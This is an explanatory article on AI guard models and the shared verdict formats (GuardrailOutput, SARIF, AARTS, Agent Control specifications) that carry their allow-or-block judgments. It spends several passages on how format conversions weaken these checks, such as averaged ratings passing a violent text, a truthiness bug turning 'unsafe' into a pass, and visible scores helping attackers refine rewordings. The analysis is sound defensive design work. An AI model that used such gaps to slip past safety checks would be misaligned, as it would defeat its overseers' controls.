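# What Information Is Lost When AI Safety Judgments Are Put into a Shared Format

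## Guard models, safety verdicts and the shared formats that carry them

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a prompt, a response or an action breaks a safety policy. It is dedicated to this task and runs beside the main AI system. Developers also call it a guardrail model or a guardrail. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA (which makes several of the tested models), places guards at two points. One screens the prompt before the main model receives it, and the other screens the response before the user receives it, since a harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. AI agents act through external tools, which creates more places to check. Alirion's *Guardrail Definition Specification*, a published format for agent software, adds the instructions an agent is about to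 send to a tool and the result the tool returns. Draft standards such as *AARTS* specify where agent platforms must allow such checks.

The host is the application or agent platform that calls the guard. For each item, the guard returns a verdict to the host, increasingly in a shared format, which is a fixed set of fields that every guard's answer has to fit. The fields typically include an allow-or-block value and a hazard category from a fixed list, and sometimes a score. A shared format lets a host treat many different guards alike, but anything in a guard's judgment that doesn't fit those fields may never reach the host.

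### From a message to a verdict

Suppose a nurse using an information service for nurses and a teenager using a chat app for teenagers ask, in the same words, what amount of a common painkiller is dangerous. The nurse may need the answer to recognise an overdose, while the teenager may be curious, worried about a friend, or thinking of taking that amount. The two services therefore have good reason to treat the question differently. They write down that difference in their policies, the rules that define what counts as a violation in a given setting.

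The documentation page *Llama Guard*, from Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, describes how Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 checks a message. Software first wraps the message in a template that lists 14 hazard categories, such as violent crimes. The categories come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model's native output is a short text, either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories it finds violated. A converter searches this text for "unsafe", sets a yes-or-no field accordingly, and turns each code into a category entry, which gives the host a result it can act on.

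In this arrangement, Llama Guard's policy is the list of categories in the template. Other guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a policy that the customer writes. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the policy goes in as the model's standing instructions, and that the model reasons about the message before ending its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The nurses' service and the teenagers' app could run this model with different policies and get opposite but correct answers to the painkiller question.

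A verdict can have two parts, a finding that records what the guard detected and a decision about what to do. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, a record type for logging findings, requires a risk category and a severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if the finding is right. A numeric score and the policy's name and version are optional. In Alirion's format, the decision for a scored check can be to block, warn, log or escalate. Each agent's configuration sets the action and the severity at which it starts, so the same finding can stop a message on one host and only be logged on another.

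### Thresholds and error rates

Many guards return scores, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a message counts as a violation. OpenAI's moderation service scores a message in 13 categories. Mozilla.ai's converter for it, documented in *OpenAI Moderation*, applies a default threshold of 0.5 to the highest of those scores. In the worked example in *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail*, a violent threat scores about 0.95 and fails. Lowering the threshold catches more borderline messages, including innocent ones. Raising it has a limited effect because the converter also fails any message that OpenAI has flagged, whatever the threshold. A customer can therefore make this guard stricter than OpenAI's own judgment but not more lenient.

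Four counts describe how well a guard performs at a given threshold. The invented figures below cover 1,000 messages, 70 of which break the policy. That is roughly the proportion of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that Artificial Analysis used in its comparison.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message breaks the policy | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Message is acceptable | 93 | 837 | 930 |
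| Total | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches: 56 of 70, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 56 of 149, or about 38%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the guard wrongly flags, here 93 of 930, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

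which comes to about 0.51. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

Precision and F1 depend on the mix of messages as well as on the guard. If the same guard checks 1,000 messages of which half are violations, with its recall still at 80% and its false-positive rate at 10%, it makes 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. Precision rises to 89% and F1 to 0.84. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of messages in the test set.

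Measured results vary in the same way. In Mozilla.ai's benchmark figures, Llama Guard has a false-positive rate of 2.8% on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 12.6% on OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that tend to trigger safety filters. The rates for gpt-oss-safeguard are 10% and 43.9%. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard has the better F1 on WildGuardMix, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, at 0.92 against 0.83. These two kinds of result diverge on messages like the painkiller question, which has alarming wording but often an innocent purpose.

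Which error matters more depends on the product. Artificial Analysis advises consumer chat and creative tools to favour letting safe content through, and clinical tools and child safety to favour recall. This seems right for the teenagers' app, but it could backfire for the nurses' service. If the guard there works from a policy written for the general public, higher recall means blocking more of the questions that the service exists to answer. Artificial Analysis adds that recall on the harms specific to a product's domain matters more than overall F1, which is the better guide here. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark of 19 guard models, gives some reason to check domain-specific recall. It found that F1 varied widely between risk categories for many of the models, and attributed this to limited coverage of particular domains.

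### Why shared formats arose

*Introducing any-guardrail* announces a Mozilla.ai software library that gives many guards a single interface. Mozilla.ai says it built the library because developers who wanted to try a second guard had to write a good deal of new code, since each guard had its own way of preparing the input, running the model and reading the answer. The library's product page, *any-guardrail*, adds that guards also differ in their prompts and labelling taxonomies, which made even evaluating them needlessly complicated.

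Guard models give their verdicts in very different forms, as the prompts that Artificial Analysis published with its comparison show. One NVIDIA guard returns a structured record with a safe-or-unsafe rating and a list of categories. Another NVIDIA guard labels the prompt and the response separately as "harmful" or "unharmful". IBM's Granite Guardian answers yes or no to whether the text meets a stated criterion, so "yes" is the bad result. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives three yes-or-no answers: one on harm in the user's request, one on harm in the assistant's reply, and one on whether the assistant refused. Artificial Analysis had to reduce all of these to a single safe-or-unsafe label before it could compare the guards.

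Mistakes in that step can be serious. In Python, which much AI software is written in, any non-empty text counts as true. A host program that uses the returned text directly as a true-or-false value for whether the check passed will therefore treat "unsafe" as a pass.

With a shared format, someone writes the conversion for each guard once, and every host can use it. In any-guardrail, users switch guards by changing a name and supplying any settings the new guard needs. Other groups have arrived at similar designs. Alirion notes that the large cloud providers differ in response shapes, versioning and severity scales, and requires anyone who connects a provider to return one standard record. OpenAI's guardrails library has a common result type, with one field for whether a check found a critical failure and another for whether the check itself failed to run.

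A common interface has considerable practical benefits, especially for outsiders, who can test guards much more easily. Mozilla.ai recalls in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that guards used to be proprietary classifiers, visible only through unexplained refusals. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study of a humanitarian use of language models, ran three guards through any-guardrail and examined, among other things, whether a policy written in Farsi led to different decisions from one in English. A common interface does not make a guard suit its setting, however. Mozilla.ai's announcement concedes that one of the biggest complaints about guards is that they do not work well in a company's own context, sometimes because the guard's taxonomy does not match it.

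### The fields of GuardrailOutput

Every guard in any-guardrail returns the same record, GuardrailOutput, which has to serve a wide range of tools. Mozilla.ai's catalogue, *Guardrails*, lists about forty entries, including detectors for attempts to hijack a model's instructions, a classifier for Polish, a tool that finds personal data, and general-purpose judges that grade a response from 1 to 10. The table draws on the field definitions in *Types* and the short descriptions in the project's README, *any-guardrail*.

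| Field | What it holds | Can it be empty? |
|---|---|---|
| valid | True if the content passed, false if it failed | No |
| score | A risk score from about 0 to 1, higher meaning riskier | Yes |
| categories | One entry for each hazard category on which the guard reports | Yes, as an empty list |
| spans | The exact stretches of text that the guard flagged | Yes |
| explanation | A readable rationale, or the text that the guard generated | Yes |
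| action | What the provider recommends, such as "block"; advisory only | Yes |
| usage | The model's name, the time taken and the amount of text processed | Yes |
| extra | Further structured details specific to one guard | Yes |
| raw | The provider's original response | Yes |

A tenth field, modified_text, has room for an altered copy of the text, for example one without personal data.

Only the first field, a true-or-false value, always carries information, so a host that has to work with every guard in the catalogue can't rely on the others. Each category entry needs a name, but its description, score, severity and the flag for whether the category was triggered may be missing. According to *Taxonomy*, the page that defines the library's vocabulary, a guard that produces neither a risk score nor a grade always leaves the score field empty. Llama Guard is such a guard. It also fills in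 no spans, and its explanation field repeats the generated text, which for a flagged message is the word "unsafe" and a code.

The documentation says the category field gives guards "a lossless, uniform home instead of overloading explanation". The code's history shows that Mozilla.ai was trying to fix a problem with an earlier converter for Microsoft's moderation service. That converter, which the older version of *Azure Content Safety* reproduces, filled in only valid, score and explanation. Microsoft's service rates hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence separately. The converter had no field for four ratings, so it put them as a small table of numbers in the explanation field, which was meant for a sentence. The current version of *Azure Content Safety* gives each of the four its own category entry with Microsoft's original severity number, a rescaled score and a flag, so none of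 the rating information is lost.

"Lossless" is a fair description for this kind of data, and with OpenAI's moderation service the raw field even holds the provider's entire response. But the word describes only the conversion from native output to shared record. If a guard's output doesn't include its confidence, the category field cannot supply it. GuardrailOutput also has no dedicated field for the policy behind the judgment. When gpt-oss-safeguard finds a violation, its only category entry is "policy_violation", so a reader has to look for the policy in the model's written reasoning, which may not mention it, or outside the record.

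The optional fields can also change what the compulsory one means. If gpt-oss-safeguard's reply contains no recognisable verdict, the converter fails closed by treating the message as a violation. It sets `valid` to false and notes in `extra` that it could not read the reply. A host that reads only `valid` can't distinguish this malfunction from a verdict that the message is harmful.

### The painkiller question as a verdict

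The following invented example shows what a full judgment of the painkiller question might look like on the teenagers' app.

> The user asks what amount of a common painkiller is dangerous. The earlier conversation doesn't mention distress, and the user could equally be curious or concerned about someone else. Many of the app's users are minors, and its policy prohibits giving overdose amounts. Self-harm is possible but not the most likely explanation, though the harm would be grave if it were true. Reasonable reviewers might disagree about whether the question itself is a violation. The reply should withhold the amount, ask whether the user or anyone else has taken any, and show how to reach emergency help and a crisis line.

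And here is what remains of it in a minimal verdict, also invented:

> unsafe, self-harm

In GuardrailOutput, the short version would be "false" in the valid field and one category entry. Most of the long version would also fit as free text in the explanation field, but the format doesn't require the guard to write it or the host to read it.

A full judgment for the nurses' service, by contrast, would note that the users are health professionals, that the policy allows questions about toxic amounts, and that the service should answer. But a guard that receives only the question and a fixed list of hazards cannot tell the two services apart. It could well return "unsafe, self-harm" to both, and the nurse would get a refusal.

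## When a format loses information, and when the loss matters

A shared format loses information when two different judgments produce the same message, because the receiver can't tell which one the guard made. Suppose the guard on the teenagers' app judges one painkiller question to be probably idle curiosity and another to be almost certainly a plan for self-harm. If both judgments are sent as "unsafe, self-harm", the app has to treat the two teenagers alike. Formally, a format is a function f from judgments to messages, and it loses information when f(j₁) = f(j₂) for some j₁ ≠ j₂.

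A message conveys only the information that the receiver's code reads, which may be less than the guard sent. In the earlier Python example, any non-empty text counts as a pass, so the guard's judgment is lost entirely even though the right word arrived. Pydantic's software for building agents currently treats unexpected return values this way and warns the developer. A future release will raise an error instead.

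A loss in this sense does no harm if the receiver would have done the same thing in both cases. When it does harm, the chance of repairing it depends on where the loss happened.

### Four ways to lose part of a judgment

Sometimes a shared format lacks information because nobody collected it. Mozilla.ai's page *WildGuard* explains that the converter for that guard leaves the score field empty because WildGuard outputs yes or no and gives no calibrated probability. (A guard is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about three in ten of the messages it scores at 0.3 are harmful.) Changing the format can't supply the missing score, but a different guard might. Developers can look for one because any-guardrail publishes the form of each guard's output, using the terms defined in *Taxonomy*. WildGuard is a language model, so it computes a probability for each word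 it might write. A converter with access to those probabilities could perhaps derive a score, but the score might not be calibrated.

Other information exists until the conversion discards it. NVIDIA's guardrails toolkit can use Llama Guard, and *nemoguardrails.library.llama_guard.actions* documents the code that connects them. One function parses Llama Guard's reply and returns whether the text is safe and, if not, a list of the policies it violates. Another function maps the result of checking a response to a single true-or-false value, which is true if the host should block the response. A host that uses only this value can't distinguish a response flagged for violent crimes from one flagged for abuse of a code interpreter. This loss is easy to repair because a developer could log the list before it is discarded.

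Merging is harder to notice, because the message still looks complete. Microsoft's moderation service rates four kinds of harm from 0 to 7, and the converter described in *Azure Content Safety* also computes one overall score from those ratings. By default it divides the highest rating by 7, so a text rated 4 only for hate gets the same score, 0.57, as one rated 4 only for self-harm. A developer can choose the average instead, and the converter then uses it to decide whether the text passes. A text rated 7 for violence and 0 for everything else averages 1.75, which is below the default threshold of 2, so it passes even though its violence entry in the category list is still flagged and rated 7.

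WildGuard's converter also gives different events the same value. It sets `valid` to false if either the user's request or the assistant's response is harmful. A harmful request that the assistant properly refused therefore gets the same value as one it answered in full, so a developer who uses this field to count failures will include proper refusals. An unreadable reply also produces false, as it does with gpt-oss-safeguard.

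A draft standard for verdicts on blockchain actions, among the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, adds a second field that distinguishes four states, because a one-bit decision "collapses every refusal into a single 'denied'". A related record, also in those proposals, includes a tag for how the verdict was produced. Without the tag, a verdict that an agent issued about itself would look the same as one from an independent party.

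The remaining possibility is that the information survives the conversion intact, in an optional field that no code reads.

### Unread optional fields

The clearest example comes from software security, which has had a shared format for longer. In March 2020 the standards body OASIS (2020) approved SARIF, a format for the output of programs that inspect source code for faults. Its reason was similar to Mozilla.ai's reason for any-guardrail. Developers need to combine the results of many tools, which is difficult when each has its own output format.

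According to GitLab's bug report *SARIF "kind" not handled*, the optional `kind` field in a SARIF result shows whether a check failed, passed, did not apply or needs review. If the field is absent, a program reading the file should assume the check failed. The program described in the report ignored the field, so it recorded vulnerabilities for checks that the code had passed.

GitHub has the same gap. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* says that developers can upload any valid file, but that the service will use only the properties it lists. The listed properties for results do not include `kind`. One user reported that a file recording every check in a security scan produced 657 alerts when it should have produced 5. The tool that wrote the file had used a standard field correctly, and the receiving program had accepted the file without an error.

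A program may use only part of the information in a field it reads. GitHub accepts several locations for each result but uses only the first to decide which file to annotate. It accepts up to 25,000 results from one run of a tool but includes only the 5,000 most severe.

Optional fields are easy to ignore. Because they may be empty, the host's code has to work without them, and once it does, developers have little reason to add code that uses them. The introductory example for any-guardrail on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, uses only `valid` to decide whether to call the AI model. It prints the explanation for a blocked message but does nothing else with it. That is reasonable in an introductory example, but a developer who copies it into a product will have a host that ignores almost everything the format was built to hold.

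The resulting errors can go in either direction. Ignoring `kind` produces false alarms, while if the converter averages the ratings, ignoring Microsoft's category flags lets a violent text through. A developer can test for the problem by changing only one optional field in a verdict and checking whether the host behaves differently in a case where it should. If it doesn't, the field is effectively missing for that host. A person who later opens the stored verdict can still read the field, so this kind of loss affects the immediate receiver most.

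### How much information a message contains

Information theory gives a way to measure a loss. Let S be the truth about an item, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the probability of harm is p, the uncertainty about S in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when harm and no harm are equally likely, and 0 when the answer is certain. Let X be the guard's full output. The mutual information between S and X is

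I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X),

the uncertainty about harm before seeing the output minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Now let M be the message that the format makes from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(S; M) ≤ I(S; X).

No conversion can add information about harm that the guard's output didn't contain. The host may have other information, such as who its users are, and combine it with the message.

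Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated and gives four probabilities of harm, 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, equally often. Overall, 47.5% of the items are harmful, so the initial uncertainty about whether an item is harmful is 0.998 bits. Knowing the guard's probability reduces this to an average of 0.606 bits, so the guard provides about 0.39 bits of information per item.

Suppose the format keeps only "block if at least 0.5". A "pass" then covers the items at 0.05 and 0.3, of which 17.5% are harmful on average, and a "block" covers those at 0.6 and 0.95, of which 77.5% are. The remaining uncertainty rises to 0.719 bits and the information falls to about 0.28 bits, so the format loses more than a quarter of the information about harm that the guard's scores could give the host.

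### What the loss costs

Whether this matters depends on what the receiver stands to lose. Write C_m for the cost of a miss and C_b for the cost of a false block, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Letting an item through costs p × C_m on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_b. Blocking is at least as good when

(1 − p) × C_b ≤ p × C_m, which rearranges to p ≥ C_b ÷ (C_b + C_m).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this rule, which also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. If a miss and a false block are equally bad for a creative-writing tool, its threshold should be 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false block for the teenagers' app, its threshold should be 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, so it should block many items that are probably harmless.

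The table gives each host's average cost per item, assuming it makes the best possible use of what it receives. The third row adds another one-bit format, with a threshold of 0.1.

| What the host receives | Information about harm | Writing tool (miss 1, false block 1) | Teenagers' app (miss 9, false block 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's probability | 0.39 bits | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "Block if at least 0.5" | 0.28 bits | 0.20 | 0.525 |
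| "Block if at least 0.1" | 0.21 bits | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| No verdict | 0 bits | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The writing tool loses nothing when the format cuts at 0.5, because it would have used that threshold anyway. The app, however, would use the probabilities to let through only the items at 0.05. With the binary verdict, a "pass" still leaves a 17.5% chance of harm, so letting the item through carries an average penalty of 9 × 0.175 = 1.575, compared with 0.825 for blocking it. The app's best response is to block everything, at an average penalty of 0.525, which is what it would do with no guard at all. The verdict contains 0.28 bits of information about harm but doesn't improve the app's decisions.

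In practice the app would probably do worse than that, because the message doesn't show that a "pass" means 17.5%, and the natural response to a verdict is to follow it. Following it gives an average loss of (1.575 + 0.225) ÷ 2 = 0.90 per item, which is worse than blocking everything, even though the guard works exactly as designed.

The writing tool's good result also depends on its mix of harmful and harmless messages. Suppose only 7% of its messages are harmful, as in the earlier invented table, but the guard's scores still reflect the old mix. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new rate of harm, assuming that harmful and harmless messages are otherwise the same as before. The correction lowers the 0.6 to about 0.11 and the 0.95 to about 0.61, so only the highest score now justifies a block. A host with the scores can make this correction, which gives an average penalty of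 about 0.06 per message. If it obeys the binary verdicts instead, the average is 0.21, three times the penalty for letting everything through.

Thresholds can even vary from item to item within one host. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments and bears the loss when it approves a fraudulent one. With Elkan's illustrative costs, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. AI agents present the same problem because some of their actions are easy to undo and others are not.

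### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

In the table, the format that cuts at 0.1 contains less information about harm than the one that cuts at 0.5, but it is better for the teenagers' app. A host therefore can't choose between formats by counting bits alone. The statistician David Blackwell studied a stricter comparison that holds for every receiver, however the receiver weighs different errors.

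*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats any observation whose outcome depends on an unknown state as an experiment. It calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can achieve any pattern of expected losses that they could achieve with the second. This holds whenever the second can be produced from the first by merging outcomes or adding noise, a process now known as garbling. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If κ₁ and κ₂ are the probability tables of two experiments, and κ₁ = λκ₂ for some garbling λ, then someone with κ₂ can apply λ to its outcomes and decide exactly as they would have with κ₁, so κ₂ is never the worse choice.

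The converse also holds but is harder to prove. If one experiment is at least as good as another for every receiver, then the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this for two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to any experiment with finitely many outcomes, and then removes that restriction. With two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, so one guard is at least as good as another for every host if its recall is at least as high at every false-positive rate.

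Both one-bit formats in the table are garblings of the guard's probabilities, so a host that uses its information well can't do better with either one than with the probabilities themselves. Neither format is better for every host, since the writing tool does better with one and the app with the other. A committee that writes a single threshold into a standard therefore favors, even if unintentionally, one of these hosts over the other.

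Rauh and colleagues give another example of why more bits need not mean better decisions. One of their two signals leaves less uncertainty about the state but yields an expected payoff of 3/8, against 1/2 for the other. The first signal mainly helps recognise a state where the choice makes no difference. A guard would have the same problem if it excelled at telling apart two hazards that a host treats identically. Rauh and colleagues also show that simplifying a channel's input can sometimes improve decisions. Blackwell's guarantee covers only changes to the output, which are the kind a shared format makes.

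### The argument for a minimal format

Blackwell's result assumes a receiver that knows what each message implies, responds in the best way and pays nothing for additional detail. Real hosts fall short of this, which gives the advocates of very small formats a serious argument:

1. A standard can require only what every vendor can supply, and some vendors can supply only a yes or no.
2. The receiver only has to act, so it needs only the decision.
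3. Extra fields take time, expose private data, reveal detection rules and suggest more precision than the guard has.
4. A standard verdict should therefore contain "allow" or "block" and nothing else.

IETF's *External Verifier Contract* (2026) comes close to this position, though it is an Internet-Draft, a proposal rather than an adopted standard. It covers hosts that ask a separate program to check a proof before taking a privileged action for an agent. The program must return exactly one allow-or-deny verdict in a closed format. The draft argues that such a small contract works with any proof system and is easy to test, including whether the host refuses the action after a timeout or a malformed answer.

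Access control is a more established precedent. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) specifies how a program that decides who may access something communicates with the program that enforces the decision. Neither program needs to know how the other works. In an earlier draft from the OpenID Foundation (2024), the simplest response is a single true-or-false value.

The premise about vendors is correct for compulsory fields. If a standard required a score from WildGuard, somebody would have to invent one. But that is no reason to stop vendors that have a score from reporting it, and even the compulsory part can hold more than one bit. Any converter can record whether it could read the guard's reply, so a standard could require "allow", "block" or "check failed" from everyone. Hosts could then block in the last two cases and still know which had occurred. For fields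 that only some guards can fill, a host could at least check what to expect before choosing a guard if there were a public list of each guard's output forms, like the one any-guardrail publishes.

Whether the receiver needs only a decision depends on who set the threshold. Microsoft's converter lets the developer choose it when setting up the guard. If the threshold suits the host's mix of messages and how much each kind of error matters to the host, a single bit is enough to decide whether to allow or block a message, as in the teenagers' app with its threshold at 0.1. But if one verdict goes to several hosts, no single threshold is right for all of them.

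Many receivers also have more than two possible actions. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which standardises checks on AI agents, has verdicts to allow, warn, deny or escalate, and can also have the host redact content. Access control started with a very simple answer, and its designers have repeatedly added to it. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* explains that a response may include extra data, such as a request for a stronger login or an instruction to hide particular fields. A later draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026) adds a way to request approval for access. The approval doesn't itself permit access, and the enforcing program normally has to ask for a new decision.

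Extra fields can add delay or raise privacy concerns, but how much they do so varies greatly from field to field. A number that the guard has already computed takes almost no time to send, whereas a written explanation takes time to generate. With *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model reasons before it answers, so leaving its reasoning out of the verdict saves little time. An entry in GuardrailOutput's list of flagged passages can include the passage itself, so a detector of personal data may copy that data into the verdict. According to *Types*, only the start and end positions are required, and these let a host find the passage without storing a second copy.

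Secrecy matters most when the person being judged can see the verdict. An attacker who sees a score can tell whether each rewording helped, while a plain refusal reveals much less. The host can therefore keep the score private and show the user only the refusal. Even when the policy is secret, the record can tie the decision to one set of rules without publishing them. The verdict record in the Ethereum proposal does this with a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the undisclosed policy.

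Worry about false precision is justified when a guard's scores are badly calibrated. A host that takes an unreliable 0.83 literally could make worse decisions than one that receives only "block". The sensible response is to leave the score field empty, as WildGuard's converter does, or to use coarser terms. GitHub, for instance, asks toolmakers to rate, on a four-step scale from low to very high, how often a rule's results are true. It keeps this rating separate from severity and uses both to order alerts. A binary verdict can also mislead, because in the worked example the host receives the same "block" at 0.6 and at 0.95.

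The case for a minimal format therefore holds when the receiver has only two possible actions, uses a threshold suited to its own messages and the harm its errors cause, and won't need the verdict again. Proof checking fits these conditions well, because a proof either passes or fails and there is usually no probability to discard. A simple chat filter may fit them too, if its operator chose the threshold. The case doesn't extend to a host that has to work with someone else's threshold, or to a moderator who has time to review only some of the blocked messages and would want to start with those scored at 0.6. It also doesn't extend to people who compare vendors or investigate an old decision, because they aren't deciding whether to allow the item.

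## The difference between a safety finding and a decision to allow or block

The word "block" combines a finding about an item with a choice about what to do with it. The choice often doesn't follow from the finding alone, because it also depends on the host's policy and on what else the host could do. A format that sends only "allow" or "block" treats the choice as if it did.

### Where the finding and the decision differ

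In its June 2026 announcement of the Agent Control Specification, Microsoft describes an email agent that must not write to people outside the organisation. The sample call contains a recipient's address and no message text, and the policy denies it because of the address. The policy would also deny an email saying "See you at noon" to an outside address, although a guard that checks text would correctly classify the message as harmless.

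Suppose a company's security analyst pastes in death threats that the chief executive has received and asks an assistant to sort them by how specific they are. The guard should report violent threats, and the host should still let the request through. If the operator records the report as a false positive and retrains the guard to pass such texts, the guard will get worse at recognising threats. The operator should instead change the policy for analysts.

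A host can therefore have good reason to allow or block an item, whether the item is harmless or alarming. This gives four possible combinations of finding and decision, so one bit can't record both.

Sometimes the right decision is neither "allow" nor "block". Suppose a user of the teenagers' app writes that they have been sleeping badly and that nobody would notice if they were gone. Blocking the message could leave the user more alone, so the app should reply. But a trained member of staff should also read the conversation soon, and "allow" does not provide for that.

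Microsoft's specification separates findings from decisions more clearly in a policy's input than in its output. Classifiers supply their findings as "annotations", the host adds context such as the user's role and the agent's earlier tool calls, and the policy uses both to produce a verdict. According to Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which documents the current version, the only required part of a verdict is the decision. The reason code, message and evidence are optional, so the verdict records a classifier's findings only if the policy's author copies them into one of those fields.

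### Six decision vocabularies

Published standards for access control and AI agents offer between two and five decisions. XACML, an access-control language from OASIS, has four: "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" for requests that no policy covers, and "Indeterminate" for when the deciding program cannot reach an answer, perhaps because it lacks a fact about the user. Gazitt and colleagues cite XACML as a source of the division between a program that decides and a program that enforces. An XACML decision can also come with obligations, which the enforcing program must carry out, and advice, which it may ignore.

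Two of the newer documents are easy to confuse because both are abbreviated ACS. One is Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. The other is the vendor-neutral Agent Control Standard, which now belongs to the generative AI security project of OWASP, a software security nonprofit, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*.

Descriptions of the verdicts in the Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification have changed within months. Business Wire's press release for the standard's May 2026 launch, *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, mentions allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), a post from one of the standard's founding contributors, adds asking and deferring. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* now adds a fifth verdict, "transform", to the four Microsoft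 first announced. This verdict gives the host an altered version of the content to use instead.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (AARM; Errico, 2026), a specification published through the Cloud Security Alliance, requires a policy engine to support five kinds of decision. *AARTS*, a draft from the antivirus company Gen Digital, has three.

| Specification | Possible decisions | How it expresses a need for human approval |
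|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0 | Permit, Deny, NotApplicable, Indeterminate | No separate decision, but an obligation can express it |
| AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0 | true, false | No separate decision, but the optional context can express it |
| AARTS 0.1 (draft) | allow, deny, ask | ask |
| Agent Control Standard 0.1.0 | allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | ask |
| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification 0.3.1-beta | allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | escalate |
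| AARM 1.0 | allow, deny, modify, step up, defer | step up |

Of these, only Microsoft's specification has a decision that suits the teenager's message. Its "warn" decision lets the host proceed while recording or displaying a warning. An XACML policy could get the same result by permitting the reply and attaching an obligation to notify a reviewer. With AuthZEN, the deciding program could return "true" and mention the review in the context field, but the two programs would have to agree privately on what that note means because the standard does not define the context's format or meaning.

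Similar terms in two formats can have different meanings. AARTS reserves "ask" for actions that are "suspicious but not definitively malicious". AARM's "step up" also requires human approval, but the reason could be anything, including the size of a payment that nobody finds suspicious. A converter that translates "ask" as "step up" therefore keeps the approval requirement but loses the information that the action was suspicious.

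The effect of "deny" also depends on where the check happens. OWASP's *Supported hooks* documents the Agent Observability Standard, whose three decisions are allow, deny and modify. Denying a tool call stops the call, while denying a tool's result only stops the agent from using it, since the tool has already run. An operator who counts denials would therefore count blocked payments together with payments that went through but whose confirmation the agent never saw.

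### The fields of an AARTS verdict

AARTS does more than most of these specifications to keep the finding with the decision. It requires every verdict to include a threat type and a severity, whatever the decision.

| Field | What it holds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| decision | "allow", "deny" or "ask" | Required |
| category | A type of threat, such as "prompt_injection" | Required |
| severity | "info", "warning" or "critical" | Required |
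| source | The method behind the verdict, such as "pattern_match" | Required |
| reasons | Explanations that the host can show to the user | Recommended |
| artifacts | The main items involved, such as a web address or command | Recommended |
| confidence | The engine's confidence in the verdict, from 0 to 1 | Optional |
| matched_rule_id | The detection rule that applied | Optional |
| directives | Further instructions, such as which tools a sub-agent may use | Optional |
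| suggested_resolutions | Extra choices for the user after an "ask", such as "allow_always" | Optional |

The compulsory category lets a host sort denials by type without parsing a sentence. But the category is also required for "allow" verdicts, and none of the draft's example categories fits an action with nothing wrong with it. An engine that has found no threat must therefore name one anyway or make up its own value. The draft's sample verdicts for allowed actions leave out category, severity and source.

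Severity does not determine the decision, so an engine can deny an action with a "warning" or allow one that it rates "critical". This is sensible because severity describes the finding. An engine can therefore label the teenager's message "allow" with the severity "warning". The review might still never happen, because AARTS defines "allow" as proceeding without intervention and requires logs only of "deny" and "ask" decisions. It recommends logging a sample of "allow" decisions, which may not include this message.

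The confidence field is optional, even though confidence can determine the decision. The draft recommends that engines offer sensitivity settings. A suspicious command at fairly low confidence may get "deny" under a strict setting and "ask" under a permissive one. The verdict has no field for the setting, so a host that receives "deny" without a confidence value can't distinguish strong evidence from a strict setting.

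When an engine denies an action, the draft requires the host to show the user the reasons but only encourages the engine to supply them. If the engine leaves them out, the host can show only a category and perhaps a rule number. For the outside email, the category "data_exfiltration" would alarm the sender without revealing that the recipient's address was the problem.

### When a format has no "ask"

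Joch, a control layer for agents, uses the three decisions of OWASP's observability standard, none of which is a request for approval. In an example from Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)*, an agent tries to open a support ticket about a refund, and the policy requires approval for writing to an outside system. Joch returns "deny" with the reason "external_write requires approval; approval not granted".

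Host code that reads only the decision will treat this as an ordinary refusal. Even a person who reads the reason can't tell whether a manager refused or nobody has asked one yet, because "not granted" could mean either. The right response is to stop if a manager refused and to ask one if nobody has.

AARTS also says that a host that cannot prompt a user must treat "ask" as "deny", and that hosts at the lowest level of conformance may always do so. Normally the host reports the user's answer to the engine, and after "allow_always" the engine should add the item to its permitted list. If the host never asks, the engine receives no answer, so it may keep stopping the same harmless command.

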